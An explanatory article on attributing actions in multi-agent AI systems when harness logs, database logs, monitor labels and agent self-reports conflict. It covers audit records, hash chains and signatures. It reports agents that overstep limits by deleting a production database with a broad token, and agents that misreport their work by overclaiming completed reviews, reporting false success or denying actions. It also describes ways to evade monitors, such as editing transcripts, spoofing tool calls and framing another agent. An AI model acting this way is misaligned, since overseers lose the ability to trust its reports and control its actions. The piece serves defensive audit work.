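# Attributing actions to agents in multi-agent systems when the records conflict

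## What has to be established before an agent is named

Attribution in a multi-agent system means working out which AI agent took an action and who is responsible for what followed. With one agent, this is mostly a matter of keeping records. When several agents share tools, passwords and tasks, the records of a single action can point to different agents. An investigator then has to decide what the evidence supports before anyone makes repairs, imposes restrictions or assigns blame.

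An AI agent consists of a large language model and the software that lets it act, called the harness. The model proposes a step, such as a file edit, a database command or a message to another agent. The harness carries out the step and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats until the task ends. Many copies of one agent can run at once, and each running copy is an agent instance. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) treats each instance as a distinct agent with its own context. A record that gives only the model's name or the type of agent does not distinguish between two instances of the same type.

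Reid and colleagues, who prepared their framework for an Australian government department, found in mid-2026 that companies rarely connected agents on purpose. The main exception was coding, where commercial tools start worker agents under an orchestrating agent and run parts of a job in parallel. The following fictional case uses this arrangement.

### The deleted table

A company's data team runs four agent instances. A planner, P, splits jobs between two workers, A and B, and a checker, C, reviews what the workers do. A and B log in to the company's database with the same credential. At 14:02 a table of customer records disappears.

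Four pieces of evidence turn up:

- The harness keeps a log, which is a stored record of events written by a component of the system. It lists A as the source of the deletion command.
- The database keeps a log too. It shows the command arriving under the shared credential, which fits A and B equally well.
- A monitor, here another language model that watches the agents and labels what they do, attributes the deletion to B.
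- A's self-report, meaning the agent's own account of its conduct, is that it deleted nothing.

All of these are observations, which include any evidence about an action, even traces in the outside world such as the missing table. Records of one action can conflict for many reasons, some of them innocent. Before weighing the four against each other, the investigator needs to know what they are evidence about.

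In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, together with all its backups. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent had misinterpreted a routine task, and the outage lasted 30 hours. SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* reports that the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential mismatch in a staging environment, picked up an API token with broad permissions, and deleted everything with a single call to the infrastructure provider Railway. Neither account mentions a second agent, so there was no question of which agent did it. Even so, naming the agent doesn't settle whether to fix the model, the harness, the scope of the token, or the provider's system that allowed one call to delete the backups.

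### Four questions inside "who did it?"

The everyday question bundles together at least four others:

- Which instance carried out the action? Answering this is executor attribution.
- Whose conduct made a difference to the outcome, and to what degree? This is causal attribution.
- Who authorised the agent? The person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts is its principal, and naming that party is principal attribution.
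- Who must answer for the result, whether to customers, a regulator or a court?

Suppose better evidence eventually shows that B sent the command that deleted the table, and that it did so because P's instruction named the live customer table instead of an outdated copy. Given the right name, B would have deleted the copy and nobody would have minded. The head of the data team had asked P to clear out old copies. Under the company's rules, the manager of the database platform is responsible for whatever agents do with the platform's credentials. The executor is then B, the main cause is P's conduct, the principal is the head of the data team, and the platform manager must answer to the customers. A, the agent listed in the harness log, has none of these four roles.

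The distinctions matter because each answer calls for a different repair. If B were shut down, P could still send the same wrong name to B's replacement, and retraining or re-prompting P would leave two workers sharing a credential.

*SARC* (2026), a proposal for building governance rules into the architecture of agent systems, would keep several of these facts separate in every entry of the running record. Each entry would include the agent that selected the action, the agent that issued the tool call, the tool, the whole call chain from the originating principal to the last agent, the authority in force at that moment, and the constraints that the system checked, with their outcomes. "Authority in force" means the intersection of authority along the chain, so B could do only what the head of the data team, P and B were all entitled to do. The scheme is based on the principle that "an agent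 acting on behalf of a user is not the user". Such an entry would distinguish P from B, but it would not show that P's choice of table name made the difference, because selecting an action is not the same as causing an outcome.

A public argument about Amazon Web Services concerned that gap between executing and causing. The Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, had decided to "delete and re-create the environment", setting off an outage in December 2025. *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* (CRN) quotes Amazon's reply that the event came from "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Read strictly, the two statements are compatible, because Kiro may well have executed the change while the loose permissions allowed the change to do damage. According to Fortune (2026), internal Amazon documents had originally listed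 "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a wider "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that the reference to AI disappeared from the document before the meeting for which it was prepared, which shows that written findings about cause are also records that people can revise.

It can also be hard to establish who authorised an action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a database write that starts as a human request and passes through an orchestrator, a sub-agent, a retrieval agent and a tool adapter. Every hop has a valid identity, but nobody can trace the write back to the task the human approved. The same work cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. It is unclear how representative the survey is, but even if the true figure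 were twice as high, many organisations would be unable to do this. Tracing responsibility is harder still for outsiders. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) deals with people who see an agent behave harmfully but cannot link it to its operator, because the evidence they need is in the vendor's logs.

Another question is who is accountable. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) considers several candidates, including the agent that executed a request and the framework developers who gave it unrestricted shell access, but declines to choose among them. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the choice is difficult in a planner-and-worker arrangement because the orchestrator has nominal authority but sees little of a sub-agent's reasoning, while the sub-agent controls the operation but lacks the broader context. It also warns of "moral crumple zones", in which a human operator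 is held liable for a failure they could not have prevented. The platform manager in the example may be in that position.

One option is to decide in advance who will be accountable. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) points to corporate law, which holds the firm liable as a single entity, so a court need not divide the blame among employees. Reid and colleagues similarly suggest attaching accountability to roles, such as a system owner or an approval authority, before anything goes wrong. This seems sensible, and it lets customers get redress without waiting for a forensic result. But it does not identify the executor or the cause, so a firm that has compensated its customers still needs to find out which of its agents to repair.

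### How causal and principal attribution fail

Reid and colleagues distinguish causal attribution, which concerns which agent caused an outcome, from principal attribution, which concerns who authorised the agent's action. They do not treat executor attribution separately, but doing so helps in the case of the deleted table, because all four observations are evidence about who sent the command and none is direct evidence about why.

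Principal attribution can fail even after the investigator has found the agent at fault. The agent may act through an account that several principals share, or that belongs to no principal. It may serve several people without anyone logging whose task it was working on. Or the organisation may never have linked its agents' identities to accountable owners. If A and B both serve the head of the data team, the credential they share does no harm to principal attribution, because either worker leads back to the same person. It does undermine executor attribution, so the recommendation from Reid and colleagues to give every instance its own persistent identifier, rather than one per model or agent type, matters even inside a single team.

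For causal attribution they list three mechanisms of failure.

Traceability fails when the chain of records is incomplete or scattered. The database log in the example traces the action only as far as the credential. If the harness had also lost the messages P sent to the workers, no one could say what B had been told to do.

Classification fails when the record is complete but the decisive step is still hard to identify. Suppose every message survives, and they show that P wrote "clear out the old customer table", B took this to mean the live one, and C looked at the command and approved it. The decisive step could be P's vague wording, B's reading of it, or C's approval. Reid and colleagues treat both traceability and classification as matters of better record-keeping. This is plainly right for traceability but less convincing for classification, where by definition nothing is missing from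 the record and the investigator needs some test of what would have happened if one agent had behaved differently.

Diffuse causation is the hardest case, because no decisive step exists. Suppose A, following its maintenance routine, points the company's website at a temporary copy of the customer table. B has a standing job to delete any table that nothing has read for an hour, and C has a rule to approve the deletion of idle tables. Every agent does what its instructions require, and the live table is deleted because nothing reads it any more. Reid and colleagues attribute such a harm only to the participating agents together. Naming any one instance would therefore be wrong, though some things may still need fixing, such as the rule about idle tables, and someone may still have to answer for combining the three jobs.

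### What a complete verdict contains

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) write the verdict an audit must deliver as five items, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ): the action under audit, the context in which it occurred, whether it complied with a stated policy, the responsible component or chain of components, and the supporting record's protection against alteration. They argue that a verdict missing any of them is incomplete or untrustworthy.

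We need a policy to fill in the compliance slot, so we will assume the company requires C's approval before any worker deletes a table. The four observations then yield the following.

| Slot | The deleted table | State |
|---|---|---|
| Action (s) | Deletion of the customer table at 14:02, under the shared credential | Agreed |
| Context (c) | Nothing on P's instruction, earlier attempts or C's review | Missing |
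| Compliance (ν) | No evidence that C approved, and none that it did not | Undecided |
| Responsible party (r) | Harness log: A. Monitor: B. A's self-report: not A. Database log: either | In dispute |
| Integrity (σ) | Nobody has checked whether someone could have edited the logs | Unknown, and likely to be disputed |

Only the responsible party is in dispute. The context and compliance slots are empty, and weighing A against B cannot fill them. Nian and colleagues give an example of missing context in which an agent sends an email with human approval, but the record omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier version. An auditor who sees only the final message cannot tell whether the run was clean or a retry designed to get around the rule. The compliance slot can stay undecided permanently if the system never recorded the field that the policy depends on.

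The slots also depend on each other. An auditor cannot check compliance for actions and phases that are absent from the record, and the other four slots are worth little if someone could have rewritten the record unnoticed. In the example, anyone who sides with the monitor has to explain the harness log's entry for A. Tampering is one possible explanation, but the entry could also have been wrong when the harness wrote it. Integrity checks would not catch that error, because integrity means only that entries have not changed since they were written. Integrity also doesn't guarantee completeness, which means that the record contains every event the system should have recorded.

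The slot for the responsible party covers more than one of the four questions. Nian and colleagues define the responsibility chain as running from the immediate executor back to the originating principal, and they measure how much of it an auditor can recover by the longest unbroken stretch *starting from the executor*. In the case supposed earlier, the true chain is B, then P, then the head of the data team. If the auditor can't tell whether A or B sent the command, the first link is unknown and the recovered stretch has length zero. Yet if the deletion was part of an assigned job, the rest of the chain is the same whichever worker sent the command. The measure is therefore fair for someone who wants to repair a worker but too severe for someone who only wants to know whose job it was. A chain of delegation also shows who passed the task to whom without showing whose conduct affected the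 outcome. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that tracing who caused an outcome across such chains remains a largely open problem.

Their argument for exactly five slots is informal, and they have not yet completed a full audit on a deployed system. The verdict is still useful as a checklist, mainly because it keeps an investigator from treating a name in one log as a finding.

### The order of work

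An investigator can use only what the system kept, so the first step is to build records before an incident occurs. Nian and colleagues note that later analysis cannot recover a field that no entry captured and that left no trace elsewhere. The next step is to place enforcement points, which an action must pass through and where the system can allow, hold or block it before it takes effect. An enforcement point in front of the database might have stopped the deletion, and would have recorded which instance requested it.

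After an incident, the investigator first reconciles the observations by deciding how much weight to give the harness log, the monitor and A's denial, based on how each was produced. Tests of cause come next, because rerunning the episode with one agent's conduct changed (a replay) requires at least a working account of what every agent did the first time. The investigator then either names an agent, stating which of the four questions the name answers, or withholds attribution, which means reporting that the evidence does not support a name and explaining why. The investigator should not name A or B while the only evidence is the four observations from 14:02 and the reliability of each is still unknown.

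## Why records of the same action disagree

The harness log, the database log, the monitor's label and A's self-report all concern one command at 14:02, but four processes produced them. The harness recorded what a model requested, and the database recorded what arrived and under which login. The monitor read part of these records and assigned a label. A generated its report afterwards from whatever was still in its context. All four processes can work as designed and still produce conflicting records, so an investigator should know the ordinary errors of each before suspecting anyone of lying or tampering.

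### Self-reports

An agent's self-report may be the only evidence of what it was trying to do. But a model generates the report after the event, and nothing forces the report to match the agent's tool calls (its requests for the harness to run a command or open a file).

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how far agents' accounts of their work diverge from the record of which files they read. They gave twelve models five file-review jobs, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs, and ran each job 20 times per model. One model refused three of the jobs, which left 1,140 runs. The files always fitted into the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so no agent had to skip any for lack of room. The scoring was lenient, since a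 file counted as read if a single line unique to it reached the model. A language model then compared each final reply with the list of files the agent had and hadn't read.

The agent left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. Of those incomplete runs, 52.8% claimed a complete review and a further 27.5% did not mention the unread files. The combined share of these misleading replies ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for runs that opened every file. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs long and scattered the evidence across files because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these figures are not base rates for agent work in general.

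When the instructions required agents to delegate parts of the review to subagents, more runs covered every file, but 83% to 100% of the incomplete reviews, depending on the model, still didn't disclose that they were incomplete. P's account of what A and B did would be a report of this sort, one step further from the tool calls. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues cite, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

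Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents for ordinary work rather than designed tasks. The sessions contained 355,942 tool calls. On average, the agent's closing report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session. Some omission is unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. But a model that tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone scored only 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

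Their other finding is more useful for disputes, because it concerns the direction in which reports go wrong. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of six action types, such as read, write and execute. They then calculated

repair = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] ÷ length of report,

where LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, meaning the most steps that two sequences share in the same order, with gaps allowed. A positive value means that the report looks more like the plan than like what happened. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run a test. It actually runs a command, reads the file and stops, then reports that it read and edited the file. The report shares two steps with the plan and one with the log, so repair is (2 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5.

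Across the 2,327 sessions that had all three records, the measure had a median of zero. It was negative where agents had followed their plans exactly and rose as they departed from them (rank correlation 0.55), so an agent that abandons its plan tends to give an account closer to the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion about intent, and the measure is coarse because a typical report contains four claims.

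A reports that it deleted nothing. If it had just left the deletion out of its summary, the omission would be almost no evidence about whether A deleted anything, because summaries omit about nine actions in ten. But A explicitly denies the deletion, and neither study measures how reliable denials are. Only about one claim in twenty in the developer sessions was about something the agent had *not* done. If A had planned a harmless clean-up and then done something else, a report describing the planned clean-up would be an ordinary error.

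Checking each claim in an agent's report against the logged tool calls can reveal false claims, if the log is accurate. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass", but the log showed only searches through the test files. In another, the agent reported creating a pull request, a proposal to merge code changes, when it had only inspected an existing check.

### Harness logs

Both studies used harness logs as their standard because the harness, not the model, writes them as the calls go out. However, these logs contain each call as the model emitted it, not what the receiving program got.

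Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, count five hops in a command's path from the harness to the target program, any of which can change its text. The harness packages the arguments, a wrapper passes them to a shell (the program that interprets typed commands), the shell parses them, the operating system hands them to the target program, and that program parses them again.

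The researchers' main corpus was 47,828 shell calls from 261 working sessions by six developers at one company, all on Windows. Rerunning old commands would have been unsafe, so the researchers sent each one down the same path to a "witness", a stand-in that reports what it received and executes nothing. They used the receiving program's parser to decide whether the action had changed, because two commands can be spelled differently and still mean the same thing.

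Of the 11,982 calls whose contents a hop might alter, 10.0% arrived as a different action, which is about 2.5% of all calls. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, 12.0% of the Bash tool calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text arrived as a different action. The tool's wrapper merged doubled backslashes and cut off very long commands. The cut commands failed with an error, but 80.7% of the calls with merged backslashes ran the wrong action without reporting an error.

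Whether a command arrives as written depends heavily on the set-up. On Linux, 161,214 calls from OpenAI's Codex harness all arrived unchanged. Some other harnesses on Linux altered commands, for instance by typing them into an interactive shell that expands certain characters.

Suppose that in the deleted-table example, the old copy is named `Customers` and the live table `customers`. PostgreSQL, a common database system, preserves capitals in double-quoted names but converts unquoted names to lower case. A correctly asks to delete `"Customers"`, but Windows PowerShell drops the inner quotes before the command reaches the database. Yang and colleagues found this loss in 196 of the 297 PowerShell calls that changed. The database reads the unquoted name as `customers` and deletes the live table. The harness log shows A's deletion request followed by a success message, and A's report that it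 removed the old copy looks like a lie or a mistake.

A reader of the log will tend to blame the model in such a case, because the log contains the request and the result but nothing from the hops in between. Error messages make this worse. In the Windows sessions, 426 calls failed with a parse error in Bash or Python. The hops had caused 306 of these, but each of the 306 was reported to the agent as an error in the text it had written.

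When a correct command is corrupted before it runs, agents often rewrite it, and the retries look like incompetence. Yang and colleagues asked 13 models to save a code change with a message containing quotation marks, through a launch method that corrupts them. All 13 wrote a correct command, but the intended message was saved intact in only one of 39 runs. In 19 runs, the agent reported success even though the task had failed.

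Yang and colleagues compared several methods' verdicts on 102 failures with a reference that combined human labels and execution evidence. According to the reference, the path caused 56 of the failures. A language-model judge that read each trajectory (the record of calls and results) in one go attributed 97 to the model. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, which is old by now. A stronger judge might do better, but it would still have to guess at events that the trajectory omits.

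In the PostgreSQL variation, the database log could settle the matter because it would show the name without its quotes, but it does not help tell A from B.

Harness logs can also be incomplete. Coding tools store subagents' activity in different ways, and Smyth and colleagues had to merge the subagents' session records into the main transcript before counting which files each run had read. Without that step, a file read only by a subagent would have looked unread. The merge could also put B's call under A's name, although they report no such error. Nian and colleagues mention dashboards that record prompts and tool names but leave out approvals and the caller's identity.

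A gap in the log can make an honest agent look dishonest. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, warn that missing environment records can trigger automatic flags for fabrication. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), testing the claim that a system logs every external action requires reconciling the log, in both directions, with an independent record that every relevant action must reach. The database log can serve as that record for the deletion. If it contains a deletion that the harness log lacks, either a call took another route or the harness log is missing an entry.

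### Monitors

A monitor usually reads the same trajectory as everyone else, so errors in the harness log carry over into its report. The monitor also adds an interpretation, which can be wrong.

*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) corrects an earlier result by the same author. Teams of three agents planned a trip, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong city. In June 2026 Rodrigues reported that agents made more false statements when they could see each other's output. The rate rose from 0.492 to 0.658, which Rodrigues interpreted as one agent's error contaminating the team. But the judge may have counted any statement that conflicted with the facts, including a planner's remark that the booking record has Lisbon where the task has Barcelona, which mentions the wrong city only to correct it.

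The June runs had saved only the judge's summaries, so Rodrigues re-scored 1,832 outputs from a later version of the experiment. Three judge models from different vendors gave each fact one of four labels: wrong and asserted, wrong but attributed to another source, correct, or absent. A judge that flags every mention of an error counts both asserted and attributed errors. Sharing outputs raised this combined rate by 0.200. The rate of attributed errors rose by 0.220, while the rate of asserted errors changed by −0.021, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Of 50 outputs from the planner and the advisor, 49 reported the wrong city as another party's claim and none adopted it, and Rodrigues withdrew the contamination claim.

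The evidence that the judge miscounted is stronger than the evidence that errors never spread. Only ten trials in the main comparison had shared outputs, and no human has yet checked the labels. When the agents ran on a different model, two of 40 teammate outputs adopted the wrong city. In newer trials, asserted errors rose slightly if one judge's label was enough to count an error and fell if two judges had to agree.

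This could explain the monitor's choice of B. Suppose B noticed the missing table and wrote to P that A had deleted it. B's message would contain the words "deleted the customer table", and a careless monitor might label B as the agent responsible, even though B was reporting A's action. B's report could also be wrong. In three of the 50 travel outputs, the agent attributed the wrong city to the wrong teammate.

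Simpler monitors that apply fixed rules can also miss what an agent did. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong value 15% of the time. The researchers knew both the correct result and the value each agent went on to use. In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and the agent continued with 6 without comment. One detector correctly recorded that the error hadn't spread. Another recorded no verification, because its rule looks for a repeated call. Someone who saw only the second label would think the agent had trusted a broken tool. Across eight models, such silent corrections made up between 10% and 85% of the faults that the first detector could classify.

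The verification detector also erred in the agents' favour by counting a call repeated in a loop as a check. Its agreement with a human reviewer was κ = 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two further annotators, who couldn't see the automatic labels, agreed with each other no better, so the low agreement must be partly due to the question itself. Whether C really checked the deletion command is the same kind of question, and an investigator shouldn't expect a label to answer it reliably.

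An infrastructure fault can also be mislabelled as a model fault. In a chemistry task, the server that ran gpt-oss-20b sometimes failed to recognise the model's tool calls and returned them as plain text, which ended the run. The model got 52% right when scored by final answers alone, but 97% on the runs that the server handled properly.

Monitors don't all err in the same direction, so an investigator can't apply one correction to all of them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to decide whether the log supported an agent's claims, and it accepted 67% of a sample of 99 where a human accepted 36%. The judge in the study of shell calls erred in the opposite direction and blamed the model for nearly everything. An investigator can check a label by reading the passage it rests on and by running the monitor again with different wording or a different model. When Rodrigues tried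 twelve combinations of judge and prompt, only one showed an increase in asserted errors.

### Shared credentials, clocks and handoffs

Records can conflict even when none of them contains an error. Every entry in the example's database log may be accurate, but the log identifies only a login, which two workers share. The problem is worse when agents use a person's login. According to *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026), no downstream log can then distinguish an agent's actions from that person's own. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes the same confusion when agents call online services on a user's behalf. If A and B had used the login of the head of the data team, the database log would fit any of the three.

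Untraceable calls made with a valid credential look normal in a log, so the problem may go unnoticed until someone asks who acted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore considers them more dangerous than unauthenticated calls.

Clock errors can also make records show events in the wrong order. Suppose the database log puts the deletion at 14:02:01 and the harness log puts C's approval at 14:02:03. These times suggest that a worker deleted the table before C approved it. Heinzl and Nissl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of how intrusion detectors use time, state that this conclusion holds only if the two timestamps differ by more than the sum of the possible clock errors. If the harness clock may be wrong by two seconds and the database clock by one (both figures invented), a two-second gap leaves the order uncertain. A 2007 study that they cite found that only about 74%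 of some 8,000 web servers had clocks within ten seconds of the correct time. Server clocks are probably more accurate today, but even small errors can matter because an approval and a deletion may be less than a second apart.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running distributed agents, would treat each timestamp as an interval from t − ε to t + ε, where ε is the uncertainty. If two intervals overlap, the order must be determined from other evidence, such as a message that one event depended on. If the harness can't send a deletion until it has C's approval, the approval came first, whatever the clocks show.

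Some timestamps also mark when an event occurred, while others mark when the record reached a collector, so a delay in delivery can make an action look late.

Handoffs between agents lose information that no later record restores. Shekkizhar and colleagues studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different principals and kept private files. Delegated tasks often lost or changed a condition, such as a price ceiling or an approval requirement. In the example, the head of the data team might tell P to clear out old copies once C has approved, and P might tell B to clear out old copies. P's and B's records would then disagree about whether the job required approval, even though each accurately recorded the instruction that agent received.

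In one legal task, the lead agent said it had not reviewed an expert's report because nobody had provided it. Another agent had the report, but the lead had never contacted that agent. An outsider can't distinguish this kind of mistake from deliberate deception without logs of what each agent's environment contained.

Agreement between agents can be just as misleading. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim, and the whole group could come to accept a false report of having no access. If A wrongly reports that it lacks permission to delete tables, and P and C repeat this, the investigator has three matching reports that all come from A.

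### Conflicts that vanish on the way up

In the cases so far, the investigator knows that the records conflict. But when a team has a lead agent, the final report may omit the disagreement, and that report is often the first document a person reads.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, planted 73 numerical conflicts in the documents for 11 legal review tasks. For example, two files might give different figures for a company's annual revenue. The agents had to write a report on warning signs. In one condition a single agent did all the work, and in another, worker agents read separate groups of documents and a lead agent combined their findings without seeing the documents. The pooled results cover three models, with two runs of each task.

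| Stage | Single agent | Lead with mandatory workers |
|---|---|---|
| Agents read both conflicting figures | 50.2% | 68.7% |
| Both figures reached the agent writing the report | 50.2% | 24.4% |
| Both figures appeared in the report | 18.3% | 15.8% |
| The report flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 13.2% |

Together, the workers found more than the single agent did, but they left most of what they found out of their summaries for the lead. A worker that sees only one of the two figures has no reason to mention it.

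When both conflicting figures reached the lead, its report flagged 72.2% of the conflicts where one worker had supplied both figures, but only 17.1% of those where each figure came from a different worker. Part of this difference may be due to the cases themselves, since the agents' reading choices determined which group a conflict fell into. A single agent working on the same two sets of cases flagged 33.3% and 28.6%, a much smaller gap, which suggests that splitting the figures between workers causes some of the difference.

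The conflicts in the study were about facts in documents, not about who had done what, so applying the finding to attribution is an inference, but the mechanism applies easily. Suppose A notices at 14:01 that the website is still reading the customer table, while B has an instruction that lists the same table as obsolete. A reports that its maintenance is complete, and B reports that the clean-up is complete. P combines these into a statement that all jobs finished normally. P's report contains no sign of the conflict, so an investigator who starts there would have to read the workers' own records to learn that one existed.

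Zhang and colleagues got the best results when the lead agent could choose whether to delegate and could read the sources itself, but even then the reports flagged only 24.2% of the conflicts.

### Innocent and malicious explanations

Falsification, the one type of conflict that people usually assume to be malicious, is a real possibility. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) notes that an agent's transcript is often a file that the agent's own tools can modify. Agents spoofed tool calls in the Hugging Face incident of 2026. Consistency is weak evidence against falsification, because forged timestamps can fit together perfectly. Research on intrusion detection gives limited help, because 28 of the 38 detector papers that Heinzl and Nissl checked describe designs that trust the captured evidence or place manipulation out of scope. Protecting records against alteration depends on how the system writes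 and stores them.

Still, an altered file doesn't prove bad intent, and the other types of conflict can also be deliberate. The table gives an innocent and a deliberate explanation for each type, using possible versions of the deleted-table case.

| Type of conflict | Possible form in the example | Innocent explanation | Malicious explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The database log contains a deletion that the harness log lacks | The harness stored a worker's calls in a separate file, or lost an entry | An agent used a route around the harness, or someone removed the entry |
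| Contradiction | The harness log lists A as the source, and A reports that it deleted nothing | A's report follows its plan instead of its actions, or a hop changed A's command | A knowingly denies what it did |
| Wrong identity | The harness log lists A, but B sent the command | A merge of session records put B's call under A's name | B used an identifier that points to A |
| Wrong order | The deletion appears to come before C's approval | The clocks differ, or one timestamp marks the arrival of a record | Someone added the approval later, or changed a clock |
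| Wrong label | The monitor names B, but A sent the command | The monitor mistook B's message about the deletion for the deletion | A wrote messages designed to make the monitor name B |
| Falsification | The harness log differs from an earlier copy of itself | A clean-up job or a restored backup rewrote the file | An agent or a person with write access changed the entry |

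## Building records that can settle a dispute

If the company had set up better records before 14:02, it could have ruled out most of the innocent and malicious explanations in that table. It needed entries that each identified a single agent instance, protection against later edits, and a way to detect unrecorded events.

### One credential per instance

The easiest fix is to give A and B separate database credentials. The database log would then show which worker's credential was used to issue the deletion command. The database itself records the commands it runs, so the entry does not depend on what either worker reports. If the entry showed B's credential, the investigator would have to explain why the harness log lists A, and could start by checking whether someone had merged B's session records into A's.

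Separate credentials help only if each one works for a single instance. If workers A and B can both read the file that holds their passwords, A can still log in as B. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose that each agent generate and keep its own cryptographic key, with a short-lived credential tied to it. Unlike a copied password, a copied credential is useless without the key. They also want tools and services to record each request as it arrived, "not as reported by the Agent".

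An instance also needs a name that distinguishes it from earlier copies. Suppose B crashed at 13:55 and the harness restarted it. If both copies appear in the log as B, an investigator may attribute the morning's instructions to a copy that never received them. The logging format in *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) gives each agent a lasting identifier and each session a separate one. It requires an agent that splits into parallel paths to open a new session for each path.

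### The fields of an entry

A separate credential identifies the sender of a command, but the entry needs more fields to show who requested, planned and authorised the command. The table shows the fields that *SARC* requires, filled in by again assuming that B sent the command because P's instruction named the live table, and that nobody obtained C's approval.

| Field | Entry for the deletion | Question it helps to answer |
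|---|---|---|
| Call chain | Head of the data team, then P, then B | Who requested the work? |
| Planner | P | Which agent selected the action? |
| Executor | B | Which agent issued the tool call? |
| Tool | Database client | What did the executor use? |
| Authority in force | Delete tables marked obsolete | Did the chain authorise this action? |
| Constraints checked | Approval by C: not obtained | Did the action follow the rules? |

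With this entry, the shared password would no longer matter much for identifying the executor, as long as the harness filled in the executor field correctly. A separate database credential provides an independent check on that field.

The planner field is harder to fill in, because P chose the table but B's model wrote the command. If P had only asked B to clear out old tables, and B had chosen which one, the planner would arguably be B. The company would need a rule for such cases before an incident, or two components could fill in the field differently.

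*SARC* also requires P's record to contain each worker's full entry, because a summary such as "the team removed old tables" leaves out which worker removed them. The entries form a tree, with each worker's actions under the assignment that started them. If P gave B two jobs at 14:00, the tree shows which one led to the deletion, whereas a chronological list may not. *SARC* uses the term "attribution dilution" for a record in which every action has a named executor but nobody can trace the actions back to the original request.

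Kühlewind and Birkholz divide recording among the participants. The user's side records requests and approvals, agents record their actions and delegations, and services record what reached them. A shared identifier links the records of one job, and each record refers to the event before it. Changes in permission have a separate type of record, so an investigator could replay the grants, approvals and expiries in order and work out what B was allowed to do at 14:02.

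### How hashes, signatures and published roots expose edits

None of these fields is worth much if someone can change B to A afterwards. Suppose the company keeps this four-entry log:

| Entry | Time | Author | Content | Hash of the previous entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:00 | P | Tells B to delete the table `customers` | none |
| 2 | 14:01 | B | Asks C to approve the deletion | 7c1e |
| 3 | 14:02 | B | Sends the deletion command | a940 |
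| 4 | 14:03 | P | Marks the job as finished | 52d8 |

A hash is a short string calculated from a piece of data. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different hash, and the function is designed to make finding two inputs with the same hash impractical. The hashes in the table are invented and shortened. SHA-256, the function Sharif specifies, gives 64 characters.

Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, which makes the log a hash chain:

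stored hash in entry N = SHA-256(entry N − 1, written in a standard layout).

The layout matters because putting the same fields in a different order would change the hash. To check the chain, an auditor recalculates the hash of entry 1, compares it with the hash stored in entry 2, and repeats this for each later pair.

Suppose someone changes the author of entry 3 from B to A, which changes the entry's hash to 1f07. Entry 4 still contains the old hash, 52d8, so the check fails. The check also fails if someone removes entry 3, because entry 4 then follows entry 2, whose hash is a940.

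However, a person who can rewrite the whole file can also write 1f07 into entry 4, and the chain will pass the check. Digital signatures prevent this. Each author signs its entries with a private key, and anyone can check the signatures with the author's public key. The signature covers the whole entry, including the stored hash. An outsider who changes entry 3 would need B's private key to sign the new version and P's to re-sign entry 4 with the new hash. B could sign a false version of entry 3, but it couldn't update entry 4 without P's key.

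Someone can still cut off the end of the log without being detected. Entries refer only to earlier ones, so no other entry contains the hash of entry 4, the last. If someone removes entries 3 and 4, the remaining two still have correct hashes and valid signatures, and the log looks like the record of a job that stopped at 14:01. Somebody outside can expose the cut only if they already hold the latest hash or know how many entries there were. Sharif's format recommends a closing entry for each session, with a hash that covers every record in it. A missing closing entry may mean that the log was cut, but a crash can also prevent the entry from being written.

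The usual remedy is to publish a Merkle root, which is a single hash that depends on every entry. For the four-entry log, the calculation has three steps:

1. Hash each entry to get h1, h2, h3 and h4.
2. Join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair: h12 = H(h1, h2) and h34 = H(h3, h4).
3. Hash the two results together: root = H(h12, h34).

The company then sends the root somewhere the keeper of the log can't alter it. In *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a system for auditing groups of agents and robots, the operator, vendors, insurer and regulator all hold the same root. If someone later cuts off entries 3 and 4, the shortened log gives a different root.

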